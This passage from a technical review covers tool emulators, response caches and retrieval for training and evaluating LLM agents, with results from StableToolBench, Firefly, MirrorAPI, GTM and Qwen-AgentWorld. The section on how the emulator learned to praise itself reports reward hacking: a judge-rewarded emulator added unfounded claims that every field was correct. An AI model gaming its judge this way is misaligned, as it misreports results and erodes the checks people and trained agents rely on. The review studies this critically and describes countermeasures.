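Without control instructions, training had little effect on Tool Decathlon scores and a small positive effect on MCPMark scores, mostly from database tasks. With the instructions, both scores rose clearly. On MCPMark, the two trained agents differ by roughly ten to twelve tasks. The gains were largest for files and Notion workspaces, while GitHub and Playwright scores didn't change.

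These results don't show that missing errors caused the weak outcome without control. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes that outcome to a lack of grounding, meaning the emulator had too little information to respond faithfully. Besides injecting faults, the control instructions supply some of that information by specifying response formats and the final state that counts as success. A third run with this information but no injected faults would show how much the faults contribute.

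Instructions that describe the successful final state could also leak hints into the emulator's responses. The team points out that the agent improved on real servers, which don't provide such hints, and that the test tasks didn't appear in training. This makes it unlikely that the gains came from exploiting the emulator. But leaked hints could still have made some training tasks too easy, so that the agent learned less from them.

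## Caching and retrieval of real responses

Control instructions can make an emulator behave more like a real service, but the emulator still invents most of the content. A cache stores the real service's responses to earlier calls and returns the same text when an agent repeats a call, so the emulator doesn't have to invent it. If a new call only resembles a stored one, the emulator can use the stored response as a guide.

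### Changing scores on ToolBench

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, combined a cache with an emulator to repair ToolBench, a benchmark that tests agents on thousands of live web APIs. Months after ToolBench's release, they reran four of its agents on one group of 200 tasks, and all four pass rates had fallen. Two of the agents could backtrack, abandoning one series of calls to try another.

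| Agent | Published pass rate | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with backtracking | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA with backtracking | 57.0% | 34.0% |

Failing APIs were one likely cause. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to 16,464 APIs, and 44.4 percent succeeded. Another 6.4 percent lacked authorization, and 49.2 percent failed for other reasons. These figures overstate how many APIs had stopped working, because about half of the failures in the last group came from mistakes in the benchmark's processing of the API documentation. Without those calls, the success rate would be about 60 percent. Most of the remaining failures in that group were connection problems, though some APIs had disappeared or changed their parameters.

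ToolBench's judge also made the scores unstable. It used GPT-3.5 to decide whether each task was solvable and whether the agent had solved it. In three runs of the same GPT-3.5 agent, the pass rate ranged from 31.5 to 37.5 percent, or from 46.5 to 55.0 percent with backtracking. The GPT-3.5 agents' declines in the table are about as large as these variations or smaller, so they could be noise. ToolLLaMA's 23-point decline is too large to be noise. For their own benchmark, Guo and colleagues selected 765 solvable tasks out of 1,100 and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

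### The virtual server

They also put a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. It identifies each call by a key with four parts:

$$k = (\text{category},\ \text{tool},\ \text{API name},\ \text{arguments})$$

When a call arrives, the server follows these steps:

1. Look up $k$ in the cache. If there is a stored response, return it.
2. Otherwise, call the real API. If the call succeeds, return the response.
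3. If the real API fails, have GPT-4 Turbo write a response. Its prompt contains the API's documentation and up to five stored calls as examples.
4. Store the new response under $k$, whether it came from the real API or from the emulator.

The cache held 164,980 responses in February 2024. About 28,000 came from data released with ToolBench, and the rest from the researchers' own experiments.

Before storing a response, a filter searches it for keywords and discards most errors, including rate limits, timeouts and authorization failures. Leaving out timeouts makes sense because caching one would turn a temporary fault into a permanent one. But the emulator is also prompted to leave the error field empty, and to write a useful response even if the stored examples are mostly error messages. This biases responses toward success, which suits a benchmark whose tools are supposed to work, but an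 agent trained on this server would rarely see a tool fail.

### Tests of stability and realism

To test stability, the researchers disabled 10, 20 or 50 percent of the working tools. Without the virtual server, each disabled tool returned a message that nothing useful was found, and the agents' scores fell sharply. When the server's emulator answered for the disabled tools, the average scores of eight agents changed by less than two percentage points, even with half the working tools disabled. Changing the version or temperature of GPT-4 Turbo moved scores by up to about four points.

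These results show that outages no longer affect the scores, but not that the emulated responses are correct, because an emulator that always returns something useful would make the scores just as stable.

Three people compared real and emulated responses for 70 APIs and chose the one that looked more like a real API's. They chose the emulated response more often than the real one, and many comparisons were ties. Separately, one person judged 45 of 50 emulated responses to be reasonable given the documentation.

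The annotators may have preferred emulated responses because they answered the call more fully, so the preference is not evidence of accuracy. The emulator is instructed to give 100 to 200 words of "rich information", while a real API may return a single number. Guo and colleagues argue that an emulated temperature only has to be reasonable. TRUSTEE's developers made a similar argument in 2026 about rain in Seattle.

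### What a cache fixes

With a cache, all attempts in a GRPO group that make the same call get the same response, so random differences between emulated responses no longer affect the attempts' rewards.

Caching also saves money, because agents often repeat calls when they attempt the same task many times. In *TVCACHE*, Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) cached real tool responses during reinforcement learning. One of their agents answered questions about videos using a paid captioning model, and the cache cut that model's token use to a third.

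### Misses, old data and permanent mistakes

With an exact cache key, any change in wording counts as a new call. In the video tasks, tools that take a question as text had the lowest hit rates, because agents phrase the same question in many ways. A tool that takes video segment numbers had a higher hit rate.

Coverage also depends on which agents filled the cache. In *StableToolBench*, the hit rate was about 12 percent when the cache held only the responses released with ToolBench. With the full cache, the rate was about 97 percent for agents whose earlier runs had helped fill it, and 76 to 91 percent for newer models. An agent's hit rate could fall during training, because its calls change as it learns new strategies.

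Stored responses also go out of date. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, reran 246 recorded trajectories on live MCP servers. Only 33 percent of the 938 completed calls returned the same result as before. Almost all the others succeeded but returned something different. Developer tools gave identical results 90 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 25 percent for searches of scholarly and government sources.

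Old data does little harm in training if the task's correct answer comes from the same recording. An agent can learn to look up exchange rates as well with last year's rates as with today's. Mixing responses from different dates causes problems. StableToolBench's server calls the live API after a cache miss, so an agent could receive a stored share price from February and a live one from May, and compare them as if they were from the same day.

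The most serious risk comes from storing emulated responses. If the emulator wrongly reports that a shop has a product in stock and the server caches that response, every later agent that makes the same call gets it, even after the real API is working again. Without the cache, the emulator might answer correctly the next time. If the server doesn't separate real entries from emulated ones, the emulator can also use the false response as an example when generating later responses.

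In reinforcement learning, a permanent mistake may be worse than a random one, because an agent can learn to rely on a permanent mistake, while random mistakes partly average out over many attempts. Yue and colleagues also write emulated responses back to their cache during training, to reduce cost. A safer design would label each entry with its source and discard the emulated ones at the end of a run.

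### Reading a balance twice

The four-part key does not include the state of the service. Suppose an account holds $500 and the cache is empty. The agent checks the balance, sends $300 to Ben, checks the balance again, and tries to send another $300.

| Call | Real bank | Cache keyed on arguments |
|---|---|---|
| `get_balance` | $500 | $500 |
| `transfer`, $300 to Ben | completed | completed |
| `get_balance` | $200 | $500 |
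| `transfer`, $300 to Ben | refused, insufficient funds | completed |

The cache stores the first two responses, which are correct. The next two calls have the same keys, so the cache returns the stored responses, which are now wrong. An agent that checks the balance after the transfer will see no change. It may conclude that the payment failed and send it again, and the cache will return a confirmation for the second payment too. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives insufficient balances and expired coupons as examples of failures that a static cache misses, and uses live servers with resettable state instead.

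Vijaya Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem in programming. An agent reads the file `foo.py`, changes it and reads it again. A cache keyed on arguments returns the old version, so the agent may think that its change had no effect.

### What a longer key costs

Their solution is to include the whole history in the key:

$$k_t = (s_0,\ c_1,\ c_2,\ \dots,\ c_t)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state at the start of the task and $c_1$ to $c_t$ are the calls so far, including the current one. In the bank example, the two balance checks now have different keys because one follows a transfer. The starting state matters because the same call can have different correct responses in different tasks. For example, the correct response to a request to caption segments 1 to 2 depends on which video the agent has loaded.

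The longer key is safe, at least for tools that behave the same way every time, but it produces fewer hits. If each of an agent's calls independently has an 80 percent chance of matching the call at the same point in an earlier attempt, a key without history gives a hit rate of at least 80 percent. With the full history, call $t$ is a hit only if the first $t$ calls all match, which has probability $0.8^t$. This falls to 33 percent by the fifth call and averages 36 percent over ten calls.

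In *TVCACHE*, average hit rates were 14 to 25 percent for command-line tasks, 33 percent for database queries and 64 percent for video questions. The paper doesn't report hit rates for an argument-only key in the same runs, so exactly how much the longer key lowered them is unknown. Rewards during training closely matched those without a cache, as they should if the cached responses are correct.

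Developers can recover some hits by leaving read-only calls out of the cache key, so that it contains only the starting state, the earlier calls that changed something, and the current call. In the bank example, an agent could look up Ben's address before checking its balance and still get a hit. Among the six video tools, only the two that load and prepare a video change the state, so agents can use the other four in any order without causing misses. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues prove that this shortcut is correct if each response depends only on the state and the arguments, and if developers correctly label the calls that change nothing. For command-line tasks, the system assumes that every command may change something, which helps explain the low hit rates.

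After a cache miss, *TVCACHE* runs the call in a copy of the real environment. An emulator has no such copy, so it has to write a response from whatever information it has.

### Firefly

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use stored responses even when a call has no exact match. They started with about 3,000 MCP servers from a public registry and kept 240, which provide 993 tools. Among other things, they required that servers keep no state between calls. This prevents earlier calls from making a stored response wrong, but it also excludes services such as banks, shops and calendars.

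Claude Sonnet 4.5 then explored the real tools, and the researchers stored every call and response. They wrote the tasks afterwards from the recorded results. For example, one task is to find out whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and how many years apart. The cache contains a lookup for each domain, giving the years 1994 and 1997. This order ensures that the cache contains everything needed for each task's recorded solution. The final set has 5,144 tasks, and generating the whole dataset cost about $47,000.

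During training, a program first searches the cache for the agent's call. If the call is identical to a stored one, the program returns the stored response. If it finds nothing similar, it returns an error. Otherwise, it passes the most similar stored calls to a language model, which has three options:

- If the new call has the same meaning as a stored one, the model returns the stored response unchanged. For example, the calls may differ only in whether a search term is plural.
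- If the call differs in a minor detail, the model writes a new response based on the stored ones. For example, the agent may have asked for the data in a different file format.
- If the call asks for something else, the model rejects it and the agent receives an error.

Li and colleagues also include recorded results in their prompts, but they use the same reference conversation throughout a task, whereas Firefly searches for relevant recordings at every call.

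The table shows the outcomes of 124,765 calls the agent made on the 200 test tasks, before training and at 15 points during it.

| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Identical call, stored response returned | 33.1% |
| Same meaning, stored response returned | 18.4% |
| Minor difference, new response written | 13.8% |
| Rejected by the language model | 34.7% |
| Rejected by the search program | 0.0% |

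Matching by meaning raised the share of calls answered with real output from 33.1 to 51.5 percent. Excluding rejections, 78.9 percent of the responses were exact copies of real ones. But a copy is correct only if the model matched two calls that meant the same thing, and the paper doesn't measure how often it did. Even changing a search term from singular to plural can change a real search engine's results.

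### Checking for leaked answers

When the program ranks similar calls, it puts calls from the task's own recorded solution first. This keeps responses consistent with the expected answer. A weather tool, for example, may have returned different temperatures on different days, but only one temperature matches the answer.

The ranking could also leak answers. Suppose the agent looks up `netflix.org` by mistake. If the language model treats the different domain as a minor difference, it might return the record for `netflix.com`, and the agent would get the right answer even though its call was wrong.

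To check whether answers were leaking, Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the agent's calls with the recorded ones. In successful attempts, 75.8 percent of the calls matched the recorded solution exactly, 10.4 percent had minor differences and 13.8 percent had major ones. In failed attempts, 66.8 percent had major differences. The researchers argue that if answers were leaking, agents would often succeed with badly wrong calls.

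This makes widespread leaks unlikely, but some of the differing calls in successful attempts could have received leaked answers. A more direct test would be to send the emulator deliberately wrong calls and count how often it returns the correct record.

### Training results

Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent for 300 GRPO steps. The table shows its scores in percent. Tau2-Bench contains customer-service conversations, and MCP-Atlas, like MCPMark, tests agents on MCP servers.

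| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly, test tasks | 28.1 | 41.5 |
| Tau2-Bench, shop | 49.1 | 62.7 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 36.5 | 52.5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telephone company | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| MCP-Atlas | 19.4 | 26.0 |
| MCPMark, files | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| MCPMark, PostgreSQL, easy | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| MCPMark, PostgreSQL, standard | 9.5 | 13.3 |

On Firefly's own test tasks, the agent nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 42.2 percent. Fine-tuning the same model on Claude's successful trajectories raised its score to 38.5 percent, so reinforcement learning added only a few more points. The gains on the other benchmarks are stronger evidence of useful learning, because those benchmarks don't use Firefly's cache. The airline and shop tasks also require changes to stored records, which Firefly's tools never make.

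The agent might also have adapted to the model that judged its answers and handled inexact matches. To test this, the researchers ran 15 saved versions of the agent with other models in both roles. Scores fell by about one point on average with a larger Qwen model and rose by 4.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they improved over training in much the same way as with the original model.

The paper doesn't compare this agent with one trained on the same tasks using either live tools or an emulator without recordings, so it's unclear how much retrieval contributed to the gains.

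In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) compare recorded tool responses with live tools. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about images by searching the web. For each query the agent makes, their system uses embedding similarity to find the closest stored query. It returns the stored response if the similarity is above 0.75 and an error otherwise. The average score on six benchmarks was 36.6 percent before training, 46.3 percent after training with recordings and 48.7 percent after training with live tools. Recordings therefore gave about 80 percent of the improvement that live tools did, without any paid searches during training.

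The system has no language model to check whether two similar queries ask for the same thing. An agent that asks for the population of Austria, for example, could receive the figure for Australia because the queries are so similar. The response would be text from a real page, so it would not look invented.

### Retrieval for services with state

When a service has state, a recorded response can be relevant to the call but wrong for the current state. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) describes UI-Simulator, a user interface emulator that searches for recordings using both the current screen and the agent's earlier actions. It uses the recording it finds as a guide for writing the next screen, so the match doesn't have to be exact. In the bank example, this kind of search could find a balance check that followed a transfer, which would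 show the emulator that the balance should have fallen. The emulator would still have to calculate the new amount. Trace2Env also keeps a record of the state.

### Rejecting valid calls

Rejecting a call when the emulator has no relevant evidence prevents it from inventing a response, but can also penalize an agent for a reasonable call. Suppose an agent tries to find the registration date of amazon.com in an encyclopedia instead of a domain registry. The real encyclopedia might have the answer, but if nobody recorded that lookup, the agent gets an error. If it then fails the task, GRPO makes the same choice less likely in future, and the agent may learn to avoid a tool that works.

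Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this could narrow the agent's behaviour to the paths that Claude explored. They consider the risk limited because about 24 percent of the calls in successful attempts differed from the recorded solution, and because an agent can try again after an error. Most calls in failed attempts had major differences from the recordings, which they interpret as mistakes such as asking about the wrong company.

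That last argument is weak, because the comparison measures distance from what Claude did, and a valid new approach would also differ greatly from the recordings. Running a sample of the rejected calls on the real servers would show how many were valid. Since more than a third of all calls were rejected, even a small share of valid calls among them would affect many attempts.

*DynamicMCPBench* makes the same trade-off when it scores agents. It replays recorded responses and returns an error for any call without a recorded counterpart, so an agent that finds a new solution fails the task. When people reviewed 750 results, they agreed with about 95 percent of the passes but only 74 percent of all results. Other strict scoring rules also contribute to this gap. Kamiński and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds on what agents can do. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but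 in training, an unfair failure also changes the agent.

Developers could reduce the problem by saving rejected calls and running them on the real service between rounds of training. The real responses to valid calls would then be in the cache when the agent made those calls again. This works best for tools that only read data, since running an agent's rejected payments or deletions would bring back the risks that emulation is meant to avoid.

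## Models trained specifically to emulate tools

Developers can also use recorded responses to train the emulator. A cache helps only with calls that resemble a stored one, but a model trained on many recordings can answer a new call in the tool's usual format. The evidence that its answers are also factually correct is more mixed.

### How a recorded call becomes a training example

Each example has a prompt and a target. The prompt contains the tool's description $d$, any history $h$ and the call $c$. The target is the real response, split into tokens $o_1$ to $o_n$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize

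$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(o_j \mid d, h, c, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1})$$

The emulator's training loss is low when it gives each token of the real tool response a high probability. The loss is computed only on the response, so the emulator learns to answer tool calls rather than write them. Supervised fine-tuning of an agent instead masks the responses and trains on the calls.

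*Seer* (2026), a paper on small agents for web research, uses this loss to train an emulator of searches and page visits. The search prompt contains only a short instruction and the query. The page-visit prompt gives the address and the agent's goal, so the emulator learns to write the relevant extract instead of the whole page. Leaving out the history keeps the examples short and does little harm, because one search rarely affects the results of the next.

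To emulate a service with state, a model needs the history of the session. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, any turn of a recorded session can become a training example. For turn five, the model is given the first four calls and responses and the fifth call, and it learns to predict the fifth response. The history in these examples always comes from the real environment. In an emulated session, the history contains the model's own earlier responses, including its mistakes, and the training examples give it no practice in continuing from those.

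When a phone or browser is slow, a raw recording may show the same screen before and after a tap. The Qwen Team removes such turns, because an emulator trained on them could learn to copy the previous screen whatever the agent does.

### MirrorAPI

Guo and colleagues, who had stabilized ToolBench with a cache, trained an emulator called MirrorAPI in 2025. They collected API descriptions from RapidAPI, a marketplace of web APIs, and checked which APIs still worked. Language models told only to write requests produced simple, repetitive ones, so the researchers had a model first describe a situation in which someone would need the API and then write a request for it. They sent 200 requests to each working API.

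They discarded most failed calls but kept about 10,000 that failed because of a missing or invalid argument, so that the emulator would learn to reject such calls. GPT-4o then removed pairs in which the response didn't match the documentation. This makes the data cleaner, but it also removes cases in which the API doesn't behave as documented. Recordings are most useful in those cases, since a prompted emulator can already use the documentation.

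GPT-4o also wrote extra pairs modelled on real ones, partly to add data for APIs with few recordings. The final dataset has 95,872 pairs, and the paper doesn't report how many are synthetic. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 95,272 of them, covering 7,437 APIs, and tested it against eight general models. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the best general model on each measure, using GPT-4o's marks out of 10 and BLEU similarity to real responses.

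| Test calls | Mark, MirrorAPI | Mark, best general model | BLEU, MirrorAPI | BLEU, best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar APIs, many examples | 8.76 | 6.11 | 74.2 | 12.1 |
| Familiar APIs, few examples | 8.74 | 4.20 | 86.3 | 16.5 |
| New APIs, successful calls | 6.86 | 7.67 | 35.6 | 19.2 |
| New APIs, failed calls | 8.28 | 3.72 | 89.9 | 13.6 |

MirrorAPI's lead is very large for APIs in its training data, where it reproduces much of the real responses' text. Its BLEU score falls by more than half for successful calls to new APIs, so much of what it learned must be specific to those it was trained on. But it reproduces errors from new APIs almost word for word, probably because many APIs on the same marketplace return similar messages.

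These errors come only from bad arguments. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that MirrorAPI doesn't emulate connection failures. Yue and colleagues emulate them in their system, which covers 50,011 tools. An ordinary program checks each call and injects rate limits and network failures, and a fine-tuned model answers the remaining valid calls.

Guo and colleagues also tried to teach MirrorAPI why an API responds as it does. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview a request, the real response and the API's documentation, and had it explain how the API probably works. They added 44,440 of these explanations to the training data. On successful calls to new APIs, MirrorAPI scored 6.86 when trained with the explanations and 6.70 when trained without them. But its score fell to 6.51 when it wrote out its reasoning before each response. These differences are small for a test of 200 calls.

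In a more practical test of MirrorAPI, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA attempted 158 tasks with real APIs, with MirrorAPI and with GPT-4o as a prompted emulator. Their pass rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, but their pass rates with the prompted emulator were much lower. A benchmark that used the prompted emulator would therefore have understated these agents' performance.

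For StableToolBench, the researchers fine-tuned MirrorAPI further on 110,700 samples from the benchmark's cache, holding out 200 for testing. On the held-out calls, this model, MirrorAPI-Cache, had a BLEU score of 84.9, compared with 27.1 for the original MirrorAPI. Its score for successful calls to new APIs was 6.81, almost the same as the original's 6.86. The held-out calls are a random sample from the same cache, so the BLEU score measures how well the model emulates the benchmark's own tools. That is enough for a benchmark with a fixed set of tools, but it is little evidence of how well the model emulates other services.

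### GTM

Ren and colleagues trained GTM, their 1.5-billion-parameter emulator, on example calls and responses written by a language model, without recording any calls. The language model first invented subject areas such as insurance, divided them into narrower fields and wrote tool specifications for each. Specifications from two existing datasets brought the total to more than 20,000 tools. Some examples contain a single call, while others place a call at the end of a dialogue that draws on related tools.

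A third kind of training example teaches GTM to report errors. The language model breaks a valid call by giving an argument the wrong type, leaving out a required argument, adding one that doesn't exist or inserting an unsuitable value. It then writes a matching error message. Automatic checks discard examples with format errors, contradictions or a response that doesn't fit the call.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on this data and used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge the results. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed every criterion.

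| Model | Single calls | Calls within a dialogue | Faulty calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 90.3 | 53.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 98.8 | 85.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 98.8 | 84.0 | 74.6 |
| GTM, 1.5 billion | 95.5 | 86.7 | 86.1 |

GTM's clearest advantage is on faulty calls. It scored slightly lower than the larger models on valid single calls, which suggests that general models need little extra training to write a plausible response to a valid request. The judge had no real responses to compare against, and its criteria closely resemble the checks that selected the training data. The scores therefore show that GTM learned the behavior in its training data, but they don't show that its responses match those of any real tool.

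In one experiment, an agent learned to answer questions using web search, with either GTM simulating the search tool or the real Jina search API. Its score rose from 0.328 to 0.418 with GTM and to 0.424 with the real API. Each training step took 105 seconds with GTM and 661 seconds with the real API. GTM answered a single query only about twice as fast, so most of the speed-up probably came from avoiding the API's limit of 40 requests a minute.

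The researchers gave GTM the correct answer to each question, and it built its search results around that answer, so this result doesn't show that such a small model contains enough knowledge to replace a search engine.

Agent training went worse when GTM emulated a tool unlike those in its training data. The researchers removed all tools with descriptions similar to a document retrieval tool, trained GTM on the rest and then used it to emulate retrieval. The agent's accuracy reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, while an agent with the real tool rose from 0.21 to 0.40 over 100 steps. The researchers attribute the collapse to accumulated errors but don't test this explanation. When they used GTM for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the other 70, accuracy reached 0.41, but the time saving was much smaller, at about 15 percent.

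Ren and colleagues also adapted GTM to predict what happens when a program for a graphics processor is compiled and run. After further training on real test results, it correctly predicted the compilation result 91 percent of the time. About 5 percent of the programs it classified as correct were wrong, and it classified 29 percent of the correct programs as wrong. An agent trained with these predictions matched or beat the standard program's speed on 5 percent of problems, compared with 8 percent after training with the real compiler. Training with the predictions was 11 times faster. For work like this, a developer could use the emulator for early experiments and run the real compiler before trusting a result.

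### Qwen-AgentWorld: continued pre-training

The Qwen Team trained two emulators, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, and used far more data than the other projects. The data consisted of recordings from sandboxes and devices that the team ran for this purpose, from public logs, and from earlier work on its own agents. Training had three stages, each with separate data.

The first stage continues the model's pre-training on recordings and on texts about subjects such as law, medicine, finance and industrial control. The texts supply knowledge that recordings lack. A hospital's records system, for example, is hard to emulate without knowing which drugs doctors prescribe together.

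Many recorded responses teach the model very little because they mostly repeat the call. The team can't delete these turns, since later responses may depend on them, so it keeps them in the history but leaves most of their tokens out of the loss. To find them, a program compares the set of words in the call, $A$, with the set in the response, $R$:

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|} \qquad\qquad \text{Novelty} = \frac{|R \setminus A|}{|R|}$$

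Suppose an agent calls `save_note` with the text "buy milk", and the tool returns `{"text": "buy milk"}`. Three of the call's four words reappear in the response, so overlap is 75 percent. The response has no new words, so novelty is zero. The program classifies this turn as an echo and trains on only 5 percent of its tokens.

| Kind of response | Main test | Tokens used for training |
|---|---|---|
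| New information, such as a file's contents | Novelty of at least 60%, response longer than call | 100% |
| Short status after a long call | Novelty below 50%, response shorter than call | 50% |
| Largely repeats the call | Overlap of at least 50%, novelty below 50% | 10% |
| Echo | Overlap of at least 70%, novelty below 30% | 5% |

These rules work for any tool because they ignore its name and purpose. But they rely on word counts, which don't measure importance. If a tool repeats a long request but changes one account number, the rules would class the response as an echo even though the change may matter a great deal. The paper doesn't report a training run without the masking, so the masking's effect is unknown.

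### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

The second stage teaches the emulator to reason before it responds. For each of 10,250 recorded situations, a general-purpose reasoning model wrote three attempts, each with reasoning and a predicted response. A judge scored and compared the attempts, and the team kept the best one if it was good enough, which left 7,094 examples.

One published example shows why reasoning can help. An agent runs a command to fetch a page from a local web server and pass it to a program that formats JSON. The server needs Node.js, which earlier in the session turned out not to be installed. The emulator infers that the server never started, so the fetch fails silently and the formatter receives no text and reports a specific error. An emulator that only continued the pattern of similar sessions might have output a made-up page.

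Such reasoning can be long. In 129 traces the team analysed, the emulator wrote "Wait!" an average of 10.4 times per response, and 56 times in one case. The reasoning tokens add to the cost of every call the agent makes.

### Reinforcement learning with two rewards

In the third stage, the emulator writes responses to 92,308 recorded situations and receives a reward for each response. The training algorithm is GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. The team takes only one turn from each recording because training soon collapsed when many examples shared the same opening history.

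Most of the reward comes from a judge model that marks the response from 1 to 5 on the five dimensions of AgentWorldBench, such as format and factuality. Some examples also come with a small program that checks the response and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The team rescales both scores to a maximum of 25 and mixes them 9 to 1. If this is a simple weighted sum, the reward is

$$R = 0.9 \times 5\bar{q} + 0.1 \times 25v$$

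where $\bar{q}$ is the judge's average mark and $v$ is the result of the check. A response with an average mark of 4 would earn 20.5 points if it passed and 18 if it failed. Passing would be worth about as much as an extra 0.56 marks from the judge, so the check could outweigh only a modest advantage in style.

The team also tried having a judge compare the current emulator's response with one from the emulator before this stage, and choose whichever was closer to the real response. Training progressed slowly because the judge's choice was unstable when both responses were plausible but worded differently.

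The smaller emulator was trained for 440 steps. Its format score made most of its gains in the first 90 steps, while its score for consistency with earlier turns took about 250. Factuality rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5, the largest proportional gain of the five scores, but it remained the lowest.

### How the emulator learned to praise itself

Most of the reward depends on a judge's opinion, so the emulator can get a higher reward by appealing to the judge than by being accurate. This is how it learned the self-praise described earlier, such as remarks that every field was correct. The emulator doesn't need to intend this, because if one response in a group happens to include such a remark and gets a higher mark, training makes similar remarks more likely.

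*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes three countermeasures:

- The checking programs give part of the reward for a correct result, whatever the wording.
- The judge's instructions separate content that must match the real response exactly from content that only has to be plausible. A claim of success earns nothing where the judge expects, say, the exact contents of a file.
- A program extracts the predicted response from the emulator's output, so the judge never sees praise in the reasoning.

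Even with these measures, praise inside the response can influence the judge when no program checks the response and several answers would be acceptable, for example when the emulator invents a customer record. The team says the measures helped, but the paper doesn't report how often self-praise appeared before and after them.

The emulator's remarks may keep an agent in training from learning to check its work. A real database might return only the number of rows it changed, and a careful agent would then read the rows to check them. If the emulator adds that every field is correct, the agent has less reason to do so.

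### Comparison with general models

The next table shows how the three stages changed the Qwen models' scores on AgentWorldBench.

| Domain | 35 billion, before | 35 billion, after | 397 billion, before | 397 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 57.87 | 64.79 | 68.31 | 68.24 |
| Search | 25.98 | 36.69 | 30.81 | 37.82 |
| Command line | 46.13 | 53.96 | 55.30 | 57.73 |
| Software engineering | 47.58 | 65.63 | 64.44 | 68.49 |
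| All seven domains | 47.73 | 56.39 | 54.74 | 58.71 |

The smaller model gained the most, and after training it scored higher than the untrained model 11 times its size. The larger model gained four points, which put it 0.46 points ahead of GPT-5.4, a general model with no such training. The larger model's score didn't improve on MCP tools, the domain closest to ordinary tool calls.

Some of these gains may reflect the scoring method, because the reward and the benchmark use the same five dimensions. Separate tests, in which programs check for specific behaviour, partly address this concern. The smaller model's pass rate rose from 48.2 to 57.3 percent and the larger one's from 60.0 to 67.1, though GPT-5.4 stayed ahead of both. In search, however, the larger model's pass rate fell from 63.5 to 59.0 percent while its score from the judge rose by seven points, so the judge may have rewarded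 something other than accuracy.

The team also ran reinforcement learning on command-line data alone, starting from a model without the earlier emulator training. Its command-line score rose by 14.2 points, and its scores in software engineering, search and MCP tools rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 5.0. The team concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond. But the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten steps, which seems too soon for the model to have gained much new knowledge. It may also have learned to express what it already knew in a way that the judge scores higher.

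### A small emulator for state changes

*EnvSimBench* reports that a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base model did better than the best general model at updating the state, the hardest part of emulation. It predicted the new state correctly in 45.3 percent of the samples, compared with 42.3 percent for the general model. It was trained on 6,230 examples from environments that don't appear in the benchmark. Every model in the test received the stored state and the tool's code.

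The small model's lead is 12 of the benchmark's 400 samples, or about seven when the general models use extended reasoning. The lead comes from simple updates. When one value changed, the small model got 80 percent right, against 72 percent for the best general model. When four values changed, it got 40 percent right, against 30 percent. With five changes it got 2 percent right, no better than the others.

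Training improved the responses much more than the state. In an earlier run with 5,000 examples, the share of responses that matched the real one rose from 27.0 to 72.8 percent, while the share of correct states rose only from 29.5 to 35.0 percent. Adding written reasoning to those examples lowered the share of correct states to 30.3 percent. The Qwen Team's fine-tuning relied on reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning may depend on the size of the model or on later reinforcement learning.

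The mix of training examples also mattered. A model trained only on calls that change the state had the highest state score, 47.5 percent. But it never wrote the right response for calls that changed nothing, because its training data contained no errors or simple reads. An agent would have received false confirmations for failed calls.

*EnvSimBench* then used its 4-billion-parameter model in place of several large models in EnvScaler, a system that creates coded environments for agents. The number of environments that passed a quality filter rose from 191 to 204, and costs fell by more than 90 percent. The paper acknowledges that this evaluation is circular, because the filter and the model's training data overlap in distribution. The 13 extra environments may therefore show that the model has learned what the filter accepts. The lower cost doesn't depend on the filter in the same way.

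### Effects on the agent

Whether a better emulator produces a better agent matters more to a developer than benchmark scores. The Qwen Team tested this in the comparison of two emulators mentioned earlier, using tasks based on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that handle email, schedules, files, code and websites. None of the emulator's training data came from OpenClaw.

The team started with a small number of recordings from real OpenClaw agents. It turned each one into a scenario with a user's request and an initial state, such as the installed applications and the folder structure. It then varied these requests and states to produce 4,000 tasks, each with written success criteria. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on the tasks, with up to 50 turns per attempt. The largest Qwen-AgentWorld model emulated the tools in one training run, and Qwen3.6-Plus, a general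 model, emulated them in the other.

| Emulator during training | Claw-Eval | Change | QwenClawBench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | 65.4 | | 47.9 | |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | +1.3 | 47.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 69.7 | +4.3 | 55.0 | +7.1 |

With the general model, the agent learned almost nothing that carried over to the tests. Each score is an average of three attempts, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, but a seven-point difference on the second test is hard to dismiss.

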